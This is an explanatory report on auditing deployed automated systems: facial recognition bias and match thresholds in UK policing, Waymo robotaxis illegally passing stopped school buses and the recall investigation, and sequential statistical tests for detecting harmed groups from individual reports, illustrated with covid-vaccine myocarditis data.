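Press reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women. This ratio is much less stable than the underlying gap of nearly ten percentage points. For White volunteers as a whole, the rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as happens when one person accounts for every error in a group. A second White woman with similar errors would have roughly halved the ratio, and with no errors among White women it would have been infinite. An impact ratio in hiring can be unstable for the same reason when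 few people are selected.

The laboratory did not correct for testing several differences at once, but the gaps in false positives by race, sex and age that it called significant all remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction described earlier. A more serious problem is that it counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. As with the hiring models, the same gap can be significant in a large sample but not in a small one, so a small test is easier to pass. Testers should therefore also report the largest gap that their data cannot rule out.

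### How one threshold produces two error rates

Facial recognition software may give higher scores to photographs of two different people when both belong to one group than when both belong to another, and a single threshold doesn't adjust for this. In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches for people in each of two groups, A and B, who aren't in the database. The highest-scoring wrong candidate typically scores 60 points for group A and 68 for group B, with the same spread of scores in both groups. Police also run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and the right photograph typically scores 95 in both groups.

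| Threshold | Wrong person returned, A | Wrong person returned, B | Right person missed, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 23 | 159 | 9 |
| 84 | 1 | 23 | 85 |
| 92 | 0 | 1 | 354 |

Raising the threshold from 76 to 84 prevents 136 people in group B and 22 in group A from being wrongly listed, but police miss 76 more of the people they are looking for in each group. The ratio of wrongful listings in group B to those in group A rises from 7 to about 17 even though both groups have fewer of them, so an assessor who tracks only the ratio would think the change had made things worse.

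Using a match threshold of 76 for group A and 84 for group B would give both groups the same false positive rate. But police would then miss many more suspects from group B, and would have to sort unknown faces by race before searching.

In the real test, a higher threshold replaced one disparity with another. At 0.90 the software returned no wrong people, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A missed match harms the victim of a crime rather than an innocent suspect, and the victim may belong to a different group from the person the software missed.

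### From the test to the real database

Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly returned, because most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if probe images had the same mix of groups as arrests. The first column below comes from the arrest numbers it used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
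|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Black women's share of the wrong candidates is nine times their share of the arrests. The burden on Black people is also greater because they are disproportionately arrested. They made up 4% of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10% of these arrests, a disparity that more accurate software would not change.

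These shares are still based on the test's balanced database. If the real database resembles the arrest figures, it holds about 13 million photographs of White men, more than 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many. Each extra photograph adds another chance of a wrong match. Suppose comparisons are independent and produce a wrong match once in 10 million times for White men and once in 100,000 times for Black women. With 30,000 photographs of each group, 0.3% of searches for White men and 26% of searches for Black women would return a wrong person. With the larger numbers estimated above, the rates would be about 73% and 85%.

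The gap per search would then be much smaller than the test implies, and the overall error rate would be much higher. Each comparison with a Black woman's photograph would still be 100 times as likely to be wrong. Nobody has published a test against the full database, so the error rates in actual use are unknown.

### A higher threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to piece together what police knew. In 2022, a year after the software was upgraded, Home Office tests found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before. They also found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023, and police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased against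 women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by raising the threshold, but reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a professor who had independently reviewed facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights.

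The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a potential match doesn't show how many criminals the police would have missed, because wrong candidates also count as potential matches. If the higher threshold worked as well on CCTV stills as 0.90 did on the test photographs, finding 92% of the people in the database and returning nobody else, then only about 15% of the suspects were in the database, and about 41 of every 100 searches at the lower threshold returned only wrong people. At the other extreme, if every candidate was right at both thresholds, the higher one removed three-quarters of them because blurred stills score much lower than good photographs.

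Police could settle this by counting how many candidates from each period investigators confirmed. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* records 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a 2% match rate for the force. If a match means a confirmed identification, this suggests that most searches that return candidates do not produce one, although Scotland's custody photographs may be unusually poor.

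The searches do solve some crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes the case of Craig Walters, whom police arrested within 48 hours of an attack on a woman with the help of CCTV from a bus, and who received a life sentence. It also cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took minutes instead of around fourteen days. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. These claims support having a search facility, but they are little help in deciding where to set the threshold, because a strong match like the one the police presumably had for Walters might have cleared the higher setting as well.

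Outside bodies had no chance to weigh these arguments in 2024. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Responsibility was also divided. The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the Home Office provided the system and that the forces, as its users, had to assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, 2025).

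### Whether officers catch the false matches

The main defence of the lower threshold is that people check the results. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer have always had to examine every potential match, and that police reissued the guidance after the test. The laboratory did not test these human checks, so its false positive rates measure wrong candidates, not wrongful arrests.

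Human review could remove most of the errors without reducing the disparity. If operators rejected 95% of wrong candidates from every group, the error rate would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.005% for White women. Review would reduce the ratio between these rates only if operators were better at spotting wrong candidates who are Black women than those who are White women, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people are worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own. The task is also unusually hard because the software has selected, from millions of faces, those most like the suspect's. The resemblance that caused the software's error may also cause the operator's, so multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would understate the risk.

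By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is some evidence that the checks work, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. A year later the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published the inspection that the Home Office had requested. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that some officers relied on potential matches without enough checks. Police also did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Incomplete records would make the lack of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence that the checks work.

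The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. About 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match for operators to review. The share was 56% in 2024, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. These cases show that officers reviewing a match can accept a false one, but not how often British officers do.

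The Home Office could measure how often operators accept a wrong candidate from each group by slipping searches with known answers into their normal work, including some for people who aren't in the database. Measuring a 1% acceptance rate with any confidence would require well over 300 wrong candidates per group.

### Newer algorithms

Police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the software had since reached version 5.9, and that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had recorded improvements in later versions.

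NIST's demographic tests use far larger samples than the British one. For its first major report on the subject, in 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs from US government files, such as mugshots and visa applications. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, false positive rates often differed between racial groups by a factor of 10 to 100. But some of the algorithms for searching a database had no detectable gap in false positives, and these were among the most accurate. Many algorithms developed in Asia did not have the usual gap between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters.

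Large gaps remained in the best system of March 2025, according to research published by the Federation of American Scientists and cited by CaraComp. The system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Comparing the worst and best of many small groups produces a larger ratio than comparing broad groups. If the lower rate is tiny, a rate 358 times higher can still mean very few errors.

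The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs and found no false positives or false negatives at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. With no false positives in 3,914 searches, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.08% on the false positive rate, even if every search counts as independent, and the real database offers about 100 times as many chances of a wrong match. The test photographs were also of good quality, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithm performs on blurred ones.

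The results outside that range are more informative because the software made some mistakes there. At a threshold low enough to give false positives in 5% of searches, the laboratory found significant differences by age but not by race or sex. The old software had large racial gaps even at a lower overall false positive rate, so the new software seems fairer. At a very high threshold, the new software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

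The Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter service in 2026, but that November the inspectors still described software that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Whether the replacement fixes this in practice will depend on how it performs in live searches and on the threshold police choose. The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, leaves later changes to the national settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the threshold again if forces complain about too few leads.

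In its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor police and enforce standards. That body could use the laboratory's measurements to cap the false positive rate for every group as a safety constraint, and could require a new test against the full database before police lower the threshold.

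## Robotaxis that kept passing stopped school buses

Waymo tried to repair a fault it knew about, whereas British police chiefs withdrew the one measure that had reduced the bias in their face-matching software. In November 2025 Waymo updated all its driverless cars so that they would remain stationary for a stopped school bus. Some still drove past, and a year later the US road-safety regulator is investigating why.

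An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. While children get on or off, traffic in both directions on an undivided road must stop until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds back the arm. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where passing drivers can't see them.

### The Atlanta video and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the extended stop arm. A local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a bus that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October.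 It had only one media report and knew of no injuries, but it reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its bus cameras. Bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). In one, the car paused and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

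Waymo explained the fault in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Engineers traced the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

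On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file the recall, and the company submitted the report, covering 3,067 vehicles, eight days later. No car went to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. But the recall put Waymo's account of the fault on the public record, where outsiders could compare it with the incidents.

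Waymo's account seems incomplete. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and it links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. But Austin's recordings begin in the first week of school, and Atlanta's schools had counted violations since May, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo also describes a car that yields and then leaves too early, whereas Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. Either the fault was older and broader than Waymo thought, or some of these cars passed buses for a different reason.

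### Violations after the update

Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November that the company's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. Five had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place (Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*). These five are weak evidence against the update because they all happened by 14 November, when Waymo was still installing it, and the cars involved may have had the old software. On the day the installation began, Waymo had told the district that the problem was solved.

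The December recall only documented the November update, so the two were a single fix, although Koopman counts them as two failed fixes. Violations still continued afterwards. In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Another two or three violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of 22 videos.

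On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order a recall, opened its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one violation. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

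The car stopped, as the update intended, but a human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. The software also contributed, because it was too uncertain about a clearly signalling bus to stay stopped without requesting help. Correcting how cars predict other vehicles' behaviour would not prevent this kind of error. Suppose a fleet's cars request help with 200 signalling buses a week and assistants get 1% of the answers wrong. That would cause two violations a week, and more if the software requested help more often. Waymo could instead program the car to wait whenever it detects a stop arm, whatever the assistant says, or require two assistants to agree before the car proceeds.

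Waymo's cars are an alternative to human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus. For most of the encounter, the Waymo drove better than any other vehicle on the street.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. Nobody has reported a collision in any of the school bus violations. In January a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, but that incident doesn't appear to have involved a bus and both agencies are treating it separately.

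### How incidents become a recall

US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles that have a defect creating an unreasonable risk to safety. In 1975, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about General Motors truck wheels that broke. It held that the government could show a defect from a significant number of failures in ordinary use, meaning more than a trivial number, without identifying the engineering cause. NHTSA can therefore build a case from a pattern of incidents.

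The agency usually starts with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which it collects complaints and asks the manufacturer for records. If the concern persists, it moves to an *engineering analysis*, with more detailed tests and data. It can then press for a recall and order one if the manufacturer refuses, though most manufacturers recall the vehicles first. Waymo issued its recall during the preliminary evaluation.

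NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how the agency looks for a pattern. The agency asked Waymo for the date, place and software version for every incident, the time of any request for remote help, and video from 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It defined the behaviour broadly, to include passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. A company that fails to answer fully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

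The best-known precedent is the investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. When the agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022, it reported that in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. This suggested that the system let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, although each crash taken alone looked like the fault of a driver who wasn't watching the road. The agency widened its investigation to other crashes with the same pattern.

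Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with additional warnings for drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its analysis and opened a recall query, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. The next month it asked Tesla about 20 crashes since the update. The query was still open in late 2025.

Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because two million cars drive an enormous distance in a few months and there might have been many more crashes without it.

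### Measuring whether a fix worked

A count of incidents can rise after a successful fix if the fleet grows. Suppose a fleet has 10 incidents in its last million miles before an update and 14 in the next three million. The count is up by 40%, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million miles to about 4.7, a reduction of 53%. With *x*₁ incidents over an exposure of *E*₁ before the fix, and *x*₂ over *E*₂ after it, the comparison to make is

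rate ratio = (*x*₂ ÷ *E*₂) ÷ (*x*₁ ÷ *E*₁).

This ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 24 incidents. Three-quarters of the miles were driven after the update, so if the update had no effect, about 18 of the incidents would be expected in that period. Only 14 occurred then, and a result at least this favourable would happen by chance about one time in 18. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 80% to a small rise, so the 53% reduction is promising but not established. An operator that repeats the test every week until it gets a good result also needs a stricter standard, such as those used in sequential testing.

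According to NHTSA, a majority of the incidents happened after the update. This shows that the behaviour continued, but not that the update had no effect. Waymo's cars had the faulty release for about three months before the update was complete, and the period since is much longer. If the cars had passed 40 buses in three school months before the update and 60 in nine school months after it, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the update even though the monthly rate had halved.

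Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because robotaxis drive at night, at weekends and through the summer holidays, when there are hardly any school buses on the road. A company could halve its violations per mile by adding late-night trips. Dividing violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encounter would be much better, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. No answer appears to be public, though Education Week reports that Waymo has said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times each week.

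Without that number, school weeks are the best available substitute. This table combines the district's counts with Waymo's November 2026 statement that it had received no citations since March. It assumes that holidays took up about three of the eight weeks after the update.

| Period | Recorded | School weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August – 14 November 2025 (Austin) | 19 violations | about 12 | 1.5 |
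| 17 November 2025 – 12 January 2026 (Austin) | 5 violations | about 5 | 1.0 |
| April – early November 2026 (Waymo's statement) | 0 citations | about 20 | below 0.15 |

The drop from 1.5 to 1.0 violations a week is weak evidence that the update helped. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that five or fewer of the 24 violations came after the update. Waymo was also expanding in Austin at the time, so the rate per bus may have fallen further than the weekly rate did.

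The last row is much stronger evidence. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation would put the upper limit on the citation rate at about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If Waymo's statement is right and the schools kept monitoring as closely as before, something the company did by the spring made a large difference. The statement also implies that citations continued for about four months after the update that was supposed to stop them.

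### What the cameras miss

In Austin, a camera on the bus records a suspected violation, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter the recordings, and school police check the rest before mailing a citation to the car's owner (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). A change at any of these steps would change the number of citations. Suppose a district issues citations for 10 of 50 violations one year and, with more cameras, 16 of 20 the next. Citations would rise by 60% even though violations fell by 60%.

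Austin's figures are more complete than most because all 519 of the district's buses had cameras before the first Waymo violation, and staff also reviewed the earlier recordings. Koopman thinks the known cases are a small part of the total, since many districts have no cameras on their buses and, as Austin found, bus drivers may not report what they see.

Waymo has recordings from every car, and its engineers found what the company calls the first known event through its own monitoring. But a car that doesn't recognise a school bus may log neither the bus nor the violation. Comparing Waymo's logs with bus camera records would help estimate how many violations occurred. If the logs contained 30 violations in a city, the bus cameras recorded 20, and 15 appeared in both, then the logs included three-quarters of the violations the cameras recorded. That gives an estimated total of 40. The true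 total would be higher if the same conditions, such as a tree blocking the view, made both the car and the camera miss violations.

### Comparison with Austin's drivers

Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). That isn't a high standard, because about 8,000 human drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses between mid-August and 10 February (School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*), or roughly one per bus every seven school days.

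Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion by dividing violations by vehicles. Waymo had 24 violations and about 200 cars in Austin, or 12%, while he puts the figure for the city's human drivers at around 1%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road. Waymo's fleet of two or three thousand cars drives two million miles a week, so each car covers roughly three or four times as many miles as a typical American car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to three- or fourfold, which still doesn't support Waymo's claim. However, the comparison mostly reflects the months before the update, and nobody has counted how many buses either group encountered.

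The district's police also point out that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn from a fine and Waymo doesn't. But if only about 1% of drivers get a citation in a semester, more than 99% of those cited would avoid a second one by chance, even if they learned nothing from the fine. The district's transport director credits the cameras with cutting violations from 10,000–12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. The count of 8,000 by February suggests the lower figure covers only part of a year.

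A better argument for treating Waymo more strictly than a driver with one ticket is that its cars run the same software, so each violation is evidence about the whole fleet, and that one company receives every citation.

### The request to stop during school hours

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined, and Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment." Atlanta's schools made a similar request (Education Week).

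In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo answered a question about the federal investigation by citing its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record is relevant to a ban lasting more than eight hours a day, because many Waymo passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead and, on Waymo's figures, more pedestrians would have been hurt. A total ban could even have put more children at risk on their way to school.

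The same figures provide very little evidence about whether the cars were safe near stopped school buses, because such encounters are a tiny part of all driving, yet a single mistake in one could kill a child. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle until it had proof that they could. There were less disruptive ways to do this than a ban. The cars could have avoided scheduled bus stops at the times districts publish, or waited for every stopped school bus regardless of its lights. Either rule would have delayed passengers by a few minutes, and Waymo could have adopted it without first finding the cause of the fault.

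Waymo has since shown that it will restrict its service while it works on a fault. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, it limited freeway driving until engineers could find the causes, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Avoiding freeways is easier than avoiding school buses, since the cars can take other roads, but routing cars around school bus stops would have been a similar measure.

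### When a trend counts as unmitigated

An assessor has to decide which of a fleet's violations are the same kind of loss before calling them an unmitigated trend. If each software cause defines a separate kind, the fault Waymo repaired in November 2025 and the remote assistant's mistake in January count as different kinds, and an operator could keep committing violations without ever showing a trend. It is better to define the kind by what happens to people outside the car, because a child at a bus stop faces the same danger whether the car miscalculated or an assistant in Michigan clicked "No".

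The date when the operator learned of the problem is easier to settle, because Waymo had identified the behaviour by October 2025. The assessor should then allow some time for a repair, but less if the operator keeps running the service unchanged. An operator that keeps its cars away from the hazard has mitigated the trend even if it hasn't found the fault.

To decide whether a trend has stopped, the assessor needs a maximum violation rate per bus encountered, agreed before the results are in. The limit can't be zero, because a large enough fleet will eventually pass another bus. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should do at least as well in each specific situation as a careful and competent driver, who hardly ever passes a signalling school bus. If the limit were one violation in 10,000 encounters, a fleet would have to meet about 30,000 stopped buses without a violation to show with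 95% confidence that it was under the limit. That would take ten school weeks at 3,000 encounters a week. With one violation, the fleet would need about 47,000 encounters. The trend should stay on the list until the operator has that evidence.

By this test Waymo had an unmitigated trend in January 2026. It had known about the behaviour for at least three months, its cars were still passing buses after the update, and it had refused to suspend the service in school hours. Only Waymo and NHTSA have the figures needed to tell whether it still had one in November. No citations since March would be good evidence of a real repair, but NHTSA opened the query eight months after the last citation Waymo reports, and it may know of violations that never led to one. Publishing the monthly numbers of violations and of buses encountered, even without locations or video, would let others judge.

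Waymo says it will answer the agency's questions and supports more discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo's safety problems already extend beyond school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had put its cars back on freeways only five months earlier, after the construction-zone update.

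## Finding harmed groups from individual reports

NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo after a single media report, because the fleet's mileage made other incidents almost certain. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, knows only about her own refusal and can't tell whether the lender refuses people like her unusually often.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database where people can report bad experiences with one particular system, such as a lender's software or a vaccine. After each report, a statistical test checks whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. Existing catalogues of AI accidents can't support such a test because they mostly record single notable events involving many different systems. The method relies on what happens to people once a system is in use,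 unlike the face-matching tests, which used volunteers' photographs. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to be demographic. For example, grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received could expose a manufacturing fault.

### From a share of reports to a risk

Take a group G that makes up a share *μ*⁰ of the system's users and files a share *μ* of the reports in the long run. The database's administrator picks a factor *β* greater than 1 and tests two hypotheses:

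H₀: *μ* ≤ *βμ*⁰

H₁: *μ* > *βμ*⁰

Under H₀, the group's share of the reports is at most *β* times its share of the users. Under H₁, it is larger, and the test should flag the group. If *β* is 1.75, a group with 10% of the users has to file more than 17.5% of the reports for H₁ to hold.

A group could exceed this limit just because its members complain more readily. To allow for that, let *r* be the number of reports per harm among all users, and *r*(G) the same figure for the group. Mistaken reports count too, so either figure can be greater than 1. By Bayes' rule,

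*μ* ÷ *μ*⁰ = Pr(report | G) ÷ Pr(report) = [*r*(G) ÷ *r*] × [Pr(harm | G) ÷ Pr(harm)].

The last bracket is the group's *relative risk*, its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If *μ* is at least *βμ*⁰, and the group files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, then

relative risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*.

Suppose no group over-reports by more than 25%, so *b* is 1.25, and one group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the users. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

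The test works best for minorities. A group that makes up half of the users, such as women, would have to file more than seven-eighths of all reports to exceed a factor of 1.75, and a group with 60% of the users could never exceed it. An administrator who also wants to protect large groups needs a smaller *β*.

### Testing after every report

An ordinary significance test assumes that the data will be tested only once. Any group will sometimes have a run of reports by chance, and someone who tests after every report will mistake such runs for evidence of harm. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that testing at the usual 5% level after every observation gives about a 37% chance of a false alarm within 100 observations and 53% within 1,000.

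A *sequential test* demands more evidence, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level *α*, however long the test runs. Dai and colleagues try two kinds. One counts the group's reports and flags the group if, after *t* reports in total, the count reaches

*tβμ*⁰ + *C*√[2.07*t* × ln(*m*(2 + log₂*t*)² ÷ *α*)],

where *m* is the number of groups under test. The first term is the count expected if the group were exactly at the limit, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting *C* to ½ gives a strict guarantee. A smaller value, √[*βμ*⁰(1 − *βμ*⁰)], flags groups sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate and can fail early on, so this version ignores the first few dozen reports.

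With a *β* of 1.75 and an *α* of 5%, an ordinary test run once after 100 reports would flag the group with 10% of the users if it had filed about 25 of the reports. The strict sequential test requires 37.

The other kind of test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly *βμ*⁰. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

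1 + *λ*(1 − *βμ*⁰) if it comes from the group, or 1 − *λβμ*⁰ if it doesn't,

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If H₀ is true, no betting strategy can make money on average. A theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1 ÷ *α* dollars to *α*. Turning $1 into $20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level, whenever it happens.

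The gambler's money is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against H₀ that averages at most 1 if H₀ is true. In the same example, with *λ* fixed at 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.825 and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. After 100 reports, the gambler has more than $20 if at least 29 came from the group, so betting requires less evidence here than the strict count does. In Dai and colleagues' version, *λ* depends on the earlier reports because nobody knows the best bet in advance.

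### Correcting for many overlapping groups

Testing many groups at once produces more false alarms, as in the hiring study. Dai and colleagues use a stricter remedy than that study did, the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides *α* by the number of groups. With 100 groups and an *α* of 5%, each gambler has to reach $2,000 instead of $20. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.

The correction also holds when groups overlap. A report from a 25-year-old woman counts towards women, people aged 18 to 29, and women aged 18 to 29, so the three tests are far from independent. But the chance that at least one test fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however the tests are related.

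The number of reports needed grows slowly with the number of groups tested. If the group in the example files 30% of the reports, the gambler typically needs about 65 reports to reach $20. Testing 100 groups raises this to about 166, and testing 10,000 raises it to about 266. The gambler's money grows exponentially, so each hundredfold increase in the target takes only about 100 more reports.

Group size matters more. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests will usually flag the larger one first because its excess reports build up faster. An equally severe harm to a small group may therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

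### Heart inflammation after covid vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a known side effect. Some covid vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health workers. Dai and colleagues selected the covid-vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis and ran the tests on them in the order they arrived. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex with government figures on who had been vaccinated, and set *α* at 10%.

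All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first and boys aged 12 to 17 later. The table shows how many reports each test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

| Test | *β* | Men 18–29 | Boys 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate guarantee | 2 | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 2 | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Count, strict guarantee | 2 | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
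| Count, approximate guarantee | 3 | 70 (30 March) | 324 (18 May) |
| Betting | 3 | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) |
| Count, strict guarantee | 3 | 111 (20 April) | 612 (6 June) |

The alarm for boys came later partly because the US regulator didn't authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. The betting test's alarm on 8 May must have come mostly from reports about 16- and 17-year-olds.

Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times and reran the tests with a *β* of 2 to see how much the order mattered. After 100 reports, the approximate count had flagged a group in all 100 orderings, the betting test in about 80 and the strict count in about 20. Without the Bonferroni correction, the alarms would have come only slightly earlier.

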